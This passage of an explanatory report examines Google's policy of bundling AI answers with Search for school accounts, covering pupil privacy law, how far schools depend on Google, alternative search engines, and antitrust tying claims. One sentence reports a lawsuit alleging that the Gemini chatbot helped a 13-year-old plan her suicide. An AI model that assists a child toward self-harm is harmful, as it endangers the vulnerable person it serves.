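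Administrators have much more control over recommendations than over history. They can block recommendations for every pupil under 18 with one setting, but this neither stops Google saving history nor deletes what it has saved. Google still uses the history to tailor its services even when recommendations are off. It stops saving history only if the pupil turns history off or the administrator turns off the whole "Search and Assistant" service.

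Pupils have still been able to search with that service turned off. According to Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*, a help page that predates the November announcement, they then use Search much as if they had signed out, and Google neither uses information from their accounts nor saves anything to them. A school could therefore offer Search without a saved history, but it could not offer Search without AI.

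The new policy may end that arrangement. If "off" now blocks Search, a school that wants Search will have to turn on the service that saves history and rely on each pupil to turn off saving. Google could prevent this by giving administrators a separate switch for history or by keeping the signed-out version, but it has not said whether it will do either. If it does neither, schools will lose a privacy option they have now, a more specific complaint than the AFT's.

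Google expects to introduce both settings in 2027 for schools in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. It gives administrators there no reason for the delay.

### What US law requires

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), a 1974 federal law, gives parents the right to see their child's education records. Schools generally need a parent's written consent to disclose identifiable information from those records. They can share records with a supplier without that consent if the supplier does work that school staff would otherwise do, uses the records only for that work, and leaves the school in direct control of the records.

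Core services fit that exception fairly well because Google follows the school's instructions, but Search fits it badly because Google may use the data to develop new services. It is also doubtful that a search history is an education record, since the law covers records that a school, or someone acting for it, maintains, and Google keeps Search history under its own terms. Either way, parents can do little, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that individuals can't sue under FERPA. The government's main sanction is to withhold money from the school.

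The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies directly. An online service must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13 if the service is aimed at children or knows the child's age. Google treats K-12 account holders as under 18 unless an administrator marks them as adults. This setting doesn't distinguish a 12-year-old from a 16-year-old, so Google could dispute that it knows a particular Search user is under 13.

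The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces COPPA, amended its rule in 2025 and set 22 April 2026 as the main compliance date. Companies must now have a written policy on how long they keep children's data, and they may not keep it indefinitely. Pupils can delete their Search history, but neither Google's privacy notice for schools nor its instructions on the history setting give a retention period for what pupils don't delete.

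The amended rule also requires separate consent before a company discloses a child's data to others for purposes that aren't necessary to the service, which the FTC says include AI training. This affects Google less than it affects smaller suppliers, because Google builds its own models and doesn't need to send the data elsewhere.

The FTC proposed to define when a school may consent on parents' behalf, but left that out of the final rule because the Department of Education was planning changes to the FERPA regulations. Schools still depend on older FTC guidance, which lets them consent only if the company uses the data for education and for no other commercial purpose. Google can use Search data to develop new products, which is hard to reconcile with that limit.

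Google's privacy notice makes school administrators responsible for obtaining parental consent for any additional service they enable. Before a district turns Search on, it should check whether its consent forms mention Search, AI answers and saved history. It will also need to give children whose parents refuse another way to look things up.

State law can be stricter. New York's Education Law 2-d bars suppliers from selling pupils' identifiable data or using it for marketing, and requires them to agree by contract to terms for protecting it. Google has not been willing to sign such an agreement for its additional services, so New York districts have had to keep pupils' data out of those services, although teachers may use them. This is easier when pupils can search while signed out. If that option disappears, a New York district could have legal difficulty turning on Search even if it had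 no objection to the AI.

### One question from a 12-year-old

Suppose that a 12-year-old on a school Chromebook types "my mom drinks every night is that normal" into Google.

Under the old arrangement, if a district has turned the Search service off, Google still receives a pupil's question and may show an AI Overview, but it doesn't connect the question to the pupil's school account. Under the new default, Google doesn't receive the question, but the pupil may try another search engine or a personal phone.

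If the district turns Search on and the pupil's history is on, Google saves the pupil's question and the AI's reply to the account, possibly with a rough location, and can use them to tailor later results. The history can also include what the pupil goes on to enter in AI Mode, such as a description of a family argument or a screenshot of a message. Google also warns in its notice that administrators may be able to view a pupil's activity, which could lead to help for the pupil but could also expose something they wanted to keep private.

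Turning history off prevents a saved record of a pupil's searches. Google's notice still allows it to collect activity in additional services, so it may retain some data. Few 12-year-olds are likely to look for the setting before they type something they wouldn't want saved.

The Guided Learning setting probably wouldn't change much, because the question isn't homework and Google has announced no separate data terms for that mode. If the district had enabled the Gemini chatbot and the pupil asked there, the school's contract would govern the chat and no ads would appear beside it. Wherever the pupil asked, any monitoring software the school uses could record the question, regardless of Google's settings.

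### Does the AI add a risk?

Google gives a reasonable account of how it protects pupils' data. It says it shares personal information outside the company only in limited cases, such as with consent, with firms that process data for it, or where the law requires it. Pupils can view and delete their history, and administrators can have data deleted or limit its collection. According to the 2025 guide, school data doesn't follow pupils into their personal accounts or beyond graduation.

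Most of the remaining risk would exist without AI. A pupil who asks the question about drinking reveals the same family secret to Google whether it answers with an AI summary or a list of links, and the same terms cover both kinds of search. For a single query, an AI Overview adds little to what Google learns about the pupil.

AI Mode adds to this data because a conversation encourages follow-up questions, and each one may disclose something new. The saved answer can also contain a conclusion the pupil never typed, such as that a parent may be dependent on alcohol. Since the AI sometimes misses signs of distress, a pupil could leave a detailed record of a crisis without getting any help. How much more pupils disclose in AI Mode than in a search box is unknown, but Google could study this in its school pilot without publishing anyone's conversations.

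Search without AI would remove the extra risk of AI Mode but leave the account history in place, so the AFT has good reason to ask for data protection separately.

### What would meet the AFT's demand?

The AFT's own privacy standard leaves out general-purpose search, but it still helps show what the union wants. The National Academy for AI Instruction counts prompts, AI outputs tied to a pupil and location data as student data in the standard, and Search history can contain all of these. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* summarises companies' duties: they keep data only as long as they need it, report breaches within 72 hours, and remain bound to delete data after the contract ends. The AFT also announced that under the standard "students can never be tracked", which is hard to reconcile with a search history linked to a named account.

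The most direct remedy would be for Google to treat Search on K-12 accounts, including its AI, as a core service. Google already does this for the Gemini chatbot, so the legal framework exists. The school's contract would then limit what Google does with pupils' questions, and Search would stop showing them ads. Google should also keep history off until an administrator turns it on, and set a deadline for deleting whatever it saves. Google would lose some advertising and some freedom to use pupils' searches to improve its products, but schools could still use every feature they use now.

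Keeping signed-out Search would be a smaller step and would give Google less data about each pupil. But Google can't readily adapt its answers to a child if it doesn't know a child is asking. Schools can enforce the SafeSearch filter for signed-out users through the Chrome browser, but Guided Learning may well depend on the school account.

Better contract terms would also leave enforcement mostly to districts. Education Week (2026) reported that Weingarten told a September briefing she wanted the AFT's standard to become the industry's, but that the union would "keep fighting" for federal and state law. Josh Golin of Fairplay wants rules that state attorneys general and individuals can enforce in court, according to Common Dreams. Such rules would let the 12-year-old's mother go to court herself. Without them, she would have to persuade the district to act, because she has no contract with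 Google over the school account.

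## Is Google using its market power, and could it separate Search from AI?

Education International warned in November that public education must not become a captive market, one whose customers can't realistically leave. American schools are roughly in that position with Google's laptops and classroom software. They could more easily leave Search, the product Google plans to withhold.

### How much do schools depend on Google?

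About 80% of US classrooms use Chromebooks, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Schools Lawsuit* (2026). The newspaper may have taken the figure from the parents who sued Google on 1 December. The figure counts classrooms, not devices, so Google's share of all school devices could be lower. Rogelberg noted that Chromebooks made up more than half of the devices sent to US classrooms in 2017. Good recent figures for that share are scarce.

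The parents suing Google say in their complaint that about 35 million American children use its products for school, Faisal (2026) reported in *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products*. The US has roughly 55 million school pupils, so that would be nearly two-thirds. The figure is plausible if four out of five classrooms have Chromebooks, though plaintiffs have a reason to prefer a large number.

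Vendor lock-in makes it hard for a district to leave Google altogether. The district would have to move years of documents and assignments, retrain its teachers, and replace laptops that work best with Google accounts. US schools had spent more than $30 billion on pupils' laptops of all makes by 2024, according to Rogelberg, and few could afford to start again. David Monahan of Fairplay has urged schools to stop using Google products entirely if the company won't disable AI for pupils, but most districts would need years to do that.

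Google depends on schools too. Education accounted for 60% of the worldwide Chromebook market in 2025, Rogelberg reported, so a broad move away from Google would badly hurt that business. Hank Thiele, an Illinois superintendent who has worked with the company for almost two decades, told Carrillo that the policy may have done "a lot of damage" to schools' trust. He still expected Google to listen. But districts mostly deal with Google individually, and small ones have little bargaining power.

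An internal presentation from November 2020 suggests why schools matter to Google beyond what they pay. It described the benefit of exposing pupils to Google's products: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." A Google spokesperson said the documents "mischaracterized our work", according to Rogelberg.

That is an odd thing to say about a company's own slides, although one presentation may not reflect company policy. The slide also predates AI Overviews by more than three years, so it can't explain the bundling alone. But it shows that people at Google saw schoolchildren as future customers. A company that sees them this way has a reason to get pupils using its AI even if their schools never pay for it.

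### What would it cost to lose Search?

Pupils can search the web without Google, since an administrator can set a different default search engine on every managed Chromebook. But Amanda Bickerstaff of AI for Education, an organisation that trains teachers, doubted in July that schools could block Google. The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google’s AI Search poses an “unacceptable risk”* quotes her as asking, "What are you going to say? That kids can't search the web?"

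DuckDuckGo is the most obvious replacement. It lets users turn off its AI answers and has a separate address where they are already off, which an administrator could make the default. It also offers a strict filter for adult content. A district needs both settings to work together on every pupil's laptop, so a technician should test that first. DuckDuckGo says it doesn't keep a history of each user's searches, so using it would also avoid much of the privacy problem with Google's new history setting.

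Microsoft's Bing has a strict filter that schools can enforce across a network, but Bing also shows AI answers. A district considering it would need to ask Microsoft whether an administrator can turn those answers off for all pupils. Brave Search, a smaller rival, lets individual users hide AI answers, but each pupil could turn them back on, so the setting isn't much use to a district that has banned generative AI.

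| Option | Can a school avoid AI answers? | Filtering and privacy | Main work for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search with an outside blocker | Mostly, while the blocker works | SafeSearch; Google's general terms, with some extra protections for school accounts | Retesting whenever Google redesigns the page |
| DuckDuckGo | Yes, with the right settings | Strict filter; no search history for each user, according to the company | Making sure the settings hold |
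| Bing | Only if Microsoft confirms it | Strict filter; Microsoft's terms | Checking the AI and privacy settings |
| Library databases | Usually, though some suppliers have added AI | Selected sources; terms in the supplier's contract | Paying for subscriptions and keeping a librarian |

An administrator can change the default search engine quickly, but the district also has to check whether its web filter and monitoring software recognise the new engine, review the privacy terms, tell parents and teachers, and decide what pupils see if they type Google's address out of habit. For a district with one technician, this is probably several days' work spread over a few weeks.

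Results from smaller search engines such as DuckDuckGo may be somewhat worse. Fortune (2025) quoted a federal judge's finding that the size of Google's index, its stored catalogue of web pages, gives it "a key competitive advantage" over them. A pupil might notice the difference when researching a local strike in 1912, but probably not when looking up photosynthesis.

Most districts could therefore replace Google Search at a modest cost, and the captive-market argument is weaker for Search than for the rest of Google's package. Google hasn't threatened to put AI into Classroom on the same terms, but a district that couldn't leave Classroom would have little protection if Google did so.

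### Could Google take the AI out?

Google says it can't offer schools Search without AI because the two are "deeply integrated". It helps to know how the page comes together.

Google's software visits web pages in advance and stores what it finds in an index. When a pupil types a query, the software looks for matching pages and ranks them. For some queries, a Gemini model then writes a summary based on pages that Search has found, and Google places this AI Overview above the ranked links. Google can show the links without the summary, as it did for more than two decades before it added AI Overviews in 2024 and still does when a query doesn't trigger one.

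Google can already produce links without a generated summary, though not as a finished product for schools. Common Sense Media's *How to Help Kids Stay Safe with Google's AI Search* (2026) explains that choosing "Web" from the "More" menu above the results removes the AI Overview. The user has to do this again for every search, and a pupil can return to the full page with one click. The Web page is also plainer than the old results page because it leaves out features such as maps and image boxes.

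Outside blockers generally use one of two methods. Some automatically add the short code that choosing "Web" puts in the address of the results page, so the pupil gets the plain list of links. Others let the full page load and then hide the AI Overview. If Google changes the code or the layout, the blocker may fail to remove the summary until someone updates it. Hiding the summary also doesn't stop Google from generating it or receiving the pupil's query. A district has to block AI Mode separately.

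All this is good evidence that Google can separate Search from AI. Ross was more cautious, writing that "deeply integrated" explains why Google bundles them but doesn't show that a version without generative AI is technically impossible. The workarounds support a stronger conclusion because they already produce something close to that version without Google's help.

Districts object to AI that writes answers for pupils, which could be removed without changing the software that ranks pages. Google's statement is more convincing if "AI" means every kind of machine learning. Google has used machine learning for more than a decade to interpret queries and rank pages, and removing it would probably make the links worse.

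Separating Search from AI might still be expensive. Google would have to remove generated answers from every part of Search where they appear, including the box for follow-up questions, and keep them out each time it changed the design. It would also need to test this version of Search for security and safety. The company has given no estimate of the cost.

The work needed to separate Search from AI in schools seems manageable, because Google already plans to change how Search behaves for school accounts. One planned setting offers Guided Learning in place of open-ended chat, which requires software that recognises a pupil's account and changes the page. A setting that removed both chat and summaries would use much of the same software. Google may know of obstacles that outsiders can't see, but it hasn't described any.

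### Why might Google refuse?

If Google can separate Search from AI at a tolerable cost, it probably has a commercial reason not to. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher, told Rogelberg he guessed that Google was "doubling down" on its efforts to push people into using AI. Pupils who used AI Mode more would get more practice with Google's AI and have less reason to open ChatGPT. The 2020 presentation fits that explanation well.

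Jose Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology and former college president, suggested a more ordinary motive. He told Rogelberg that Google seemed to be streamlining its products, "surely reducing internal costs". At its developer conference this year, Google announced that "Google Search is now AI Search", according to TechRadar's *‘Search and AI are deeply integrated’*. To separate the two, Google would have to maintain an older kind of search for customers who pay nothing for it. Software that few people use tends to get less attention, and Google would still be responsible for any fault in a children's version.

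Google might also fear that if schools could turn off AI Overviews, other customers would ask to do the same. Many adults dislike the feature, and Google would find it awkward to explain why a hospital or a parent couldn't turn it off too.

Liability, though, seems to give Google a reason to offer Search without AI. The Next Web reported that a German court ruled in April that AI Overviews are Google's own statements, for which it is legally liable. US law has long protected search engines that link to what others have written, but it is much less clear that this protection covers text an AI model writes. Google also faces a lawsuit from parents in North Carolina who, according to Carrillo, say that the Gemini chatbot on a school Chromebook helped their 13-year-old daughter plan her suicide. That case concerns the chatbot, not Search, but a company worried about such claims would have good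 reason to let schools show children only links.

When Carrillo asked about its motives, Google only referred back to its original announcement.

### Does the bundle break the law on tying?

Tying means offering one product only to customers who also take another. US law allows many ties, such as selling shoes with laces. A plaintiff usually has to show that the two products are separate, that the seller has market power over the first and forces customers to take the second, and that this harms competition. Courts condemn some ties without fully examining their effects, but in the 2001 Microsoft case a federal appeals court required courts to weigh the harms and benefits of ties involving software such as Windows. A court would probably treat Search similarly.

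#### Are Search and its AI answers two products?

The legal test for whether Search and AI are separate products is whether enough customers want them separately to make it efficient to sell them that way, not how closely they work together. In *Jefferson Parish*, a 1984 case about a hospital that required surgical patients to use its own anaesthetists, the Supreme Court treated surgery and anaesthesia as separate products. Hardly anyone wants surgery without anaesthesia, but patients could sensibly want to choose their own anaesthetist.

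Districts can offer decent evidence of separate demand for search without AI. New York asked Google to turn off AI Overviews, Los Angeles used a tool to remove them, and DuckDuckGo finds it worthwhile to offer an AI-free version of its search engine.

In March 2026, however, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington dismissed a case brought by two newspaper publishers. Press Gazette reported that Google had successfully argued that Search and AI Overviews were not separate products. Mehta reasoned that Google's results page already combines links, ads and other features, and that if AI Overviews were a separate product, each of those might be one too. He thought the Gemini chatbot was a better candidate for a separate product.

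Mehta dismissed two more cases on 30 September. Chegg, which sells homework help, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, had complained that AI Overviews used their material and took away their readers. He wrote that their claims "fail to get out of the starting gate" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*). The tying claims failed because the companies had not adequately shown an agreement or separate products, according to *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026). The publishers had an "expectation" about how Google would treat them, Rao (2026) reported in *Are AI Overviews killing websites?*.

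These rulings don't bind courts elsewhere, and publishers who supply material to Google are in a different position from schools that use Search. A district could offer the evidence of demand that the publishers lacked. Its case might also be stronger if it focused on AI Mode, which has its own tab and works much like the chatbot that Mehta thought could be a separate product.

Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google for more than a decade and left in 2022, thinks the rulings explain the school policy. She told Carrillo that an off switch for schools would be "evidence that they can be separated" and would undermine Google's victory in court. Antitrust experts whom Carrillo consulted were not entirely convinced but didn't dismiss the idea. Google's lawyers could plausibly worry about this, but the legal test depends on demand, which the districts' complaints have already made public. Google also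 offered no such switch before the rulings, so the rulings can't be the original reason for the bundle.

#### Does Google have power over Search, and does it force schools to take the AI?

Market power is the easiest element to show. Judge Mehta found in 2024 that Google had a monopoly in general search, with about 90% of US queries. He reached that finding even though most adults can change search engines in an afternoon, which weakens the reply Google could make that school districts can do the same.

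The evidence of coercion is fairly good too, because Google says schools can't have Search without the AI. But judges usually describe tying as a condition on a purchase, and districts pay for neither Search nor AI Overviews. Under the 2024 ruling, a free service can still be a market in antitrust law, and a district could argue that pupils give Google their attention and data in exchange. That argument is harder for school accounts, where Google doesn't personalise ads. A court would also ask what a pupil loses by having to scroll past a free AI answer.

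In *Parents file lawsuit seeking to block Google's AI tools in school systems*, Mion (2026) reported the parents' claim that Google essentially forces pupils to use its chatbot. Under the new default, that claim would be weaker than one about Search, because a school can leave the chatbot off without losing anything else.

#### Does it harm competition?

Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar whose work judges often cite, thinks the case fails here. He gave his reasons in *Will Antitrust Law Force Google to Provide Search Without AI?*, published in his newsletter, The Monopoly Problem (2026), two days after Google's announcement. The law on tying exists to protect rivals from being shut out. In an old case, a salt producer made customers who used its machines buy its salt as well, so other salt sellers lost business. Schools that refuse AI don't want to buy it from anyone else either, so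 no rival loses a sale.

Hovenkamp compares them to a customer who wants a bakery to leave the nuts off its brownies. He also cites *Jefferson Parish*, in which the Supreme Court said that when a buyer would not have bought the second product from anyone, "there can be no adverse impact on competition". Courts have rejected similar complaints from cable companies that had to take channels they didn't want.

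This argument is strong for New York's elementary schools, which aren't in the market for any pupil-facing AI, but less complete for high schools. New York is testing approved AI tools there, and another district might want its older pupils to use Microsoft's chatbot, or Claude, while keeping Google for links. Google's terms would still put its own AI on a page those pupils open many times a day, and some might never use the rival tool. That is the kind of harm a claim about market power needs, although somebody would have to prove it, and pupils could still use both.

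The policy could even help competition in search. Districts that refuse the AI must find another search engine, and DuckDuckGo has already reported interest from administrators. If many districts switch, Google's policy will have given its rivals customers they could hardly have won by themselves.

Google would also argue that AI answers improve Search. Most of the teenagers and pre-teens in Common Sense Media's survey use them, though this doesn't prove they want them, since nobody can turn them off. Still, judges are reluctant to redesign a product that most customers seem content with. Under current law, a district that sued over tying would probably lose. Hovenkamp adds that customers may be worse off even when nobody has broken antitrust law.

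### What the search monopoly case changes

The US government and a group of states had already won a much larger case against Google. In August 2024 Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear beside results. It used exclusive distribution agreements to do this, as he recalled in a *Memorandum Opinion* of 5 December 2025. Under these deals, Google paid companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default on phones and browsers.

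A court ruling therefore supports critics who call Google a search monopolist. It doesn't establish that the school policy is illegal, because the court ruled against Google's distribution deals, not the design of its results page, and the case didn't involve schools.

Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025. He refused to break up Google, letting it keep its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The judgment lasts six years, and a technical committee helps oversee it, according to extracts in Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*. None of this requires Google to offer Search without AI. But if the shared data helps smaller search engines improve, a school would lose less by leaving Google than it would now.

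AI was one reason for his restraint. The Decoder quoted his view that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been "in decades (except perhaps Microsoft)". Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, disagreed and warned that the decision would let Google extend its dominance of search to AI.

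The school dispute gives her some support. If chatbots are the main threat to Google Search, putting one inside Search helps keep pupils from leaving. A court could examine that as an attempt to protect a monopoly, which would fit the facts better than a tying claim. But adding a popular feature because rivals have one is also how companies are supposed to compete. A plaintiff would need evidence that Google refused schools an off switch in order to weaken rivals, and none has emerged.

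Both sides have appealed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed on 21 October, defends the government's victory and sets out the government's own challenge. The appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument. If Google gets the 2024 finding overturned, anyone who sues over the school policy will have to prove Google's market power from scratch.

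### Have regulators acted?

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, was among the first to call the school policy an abuse of monopoly. She accused Google of using its power in search to coerce schools into adopting AI, according to *Google Gemini Schools Opt-Out Now Blocks Search Access* (Mills, 2026). Her opinion carries weight because she spent years enforcing antitrust law, but it isn't an official finding, and she isn't a neutral observer because she helped lead Mayor Mamdani's transition into office.

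Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Google's chief executive to demand that schools be able to keep Search and disable the AI. CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026) quotes him as saying the company was putting schools in an "impossible position". On 1 December Democratic lawmakers asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate, according to Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026). Bot Mutiny reported that they included three members of the House of Representatives. Their party doesn't control either agency, so they can't order an investigation.

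Neither agency appeared to have opened an investigation into the school policy by early December. Unlike a district that sues, the FTC can also act against "unfair methods of competition", a broader category than tying. It would still have to persuade a court that Google had harmed competition, and Hovenkamp's objection would apply there too. Even a quick investigation would be unlikely to finish before early 2027, when districts expect to have to choose.
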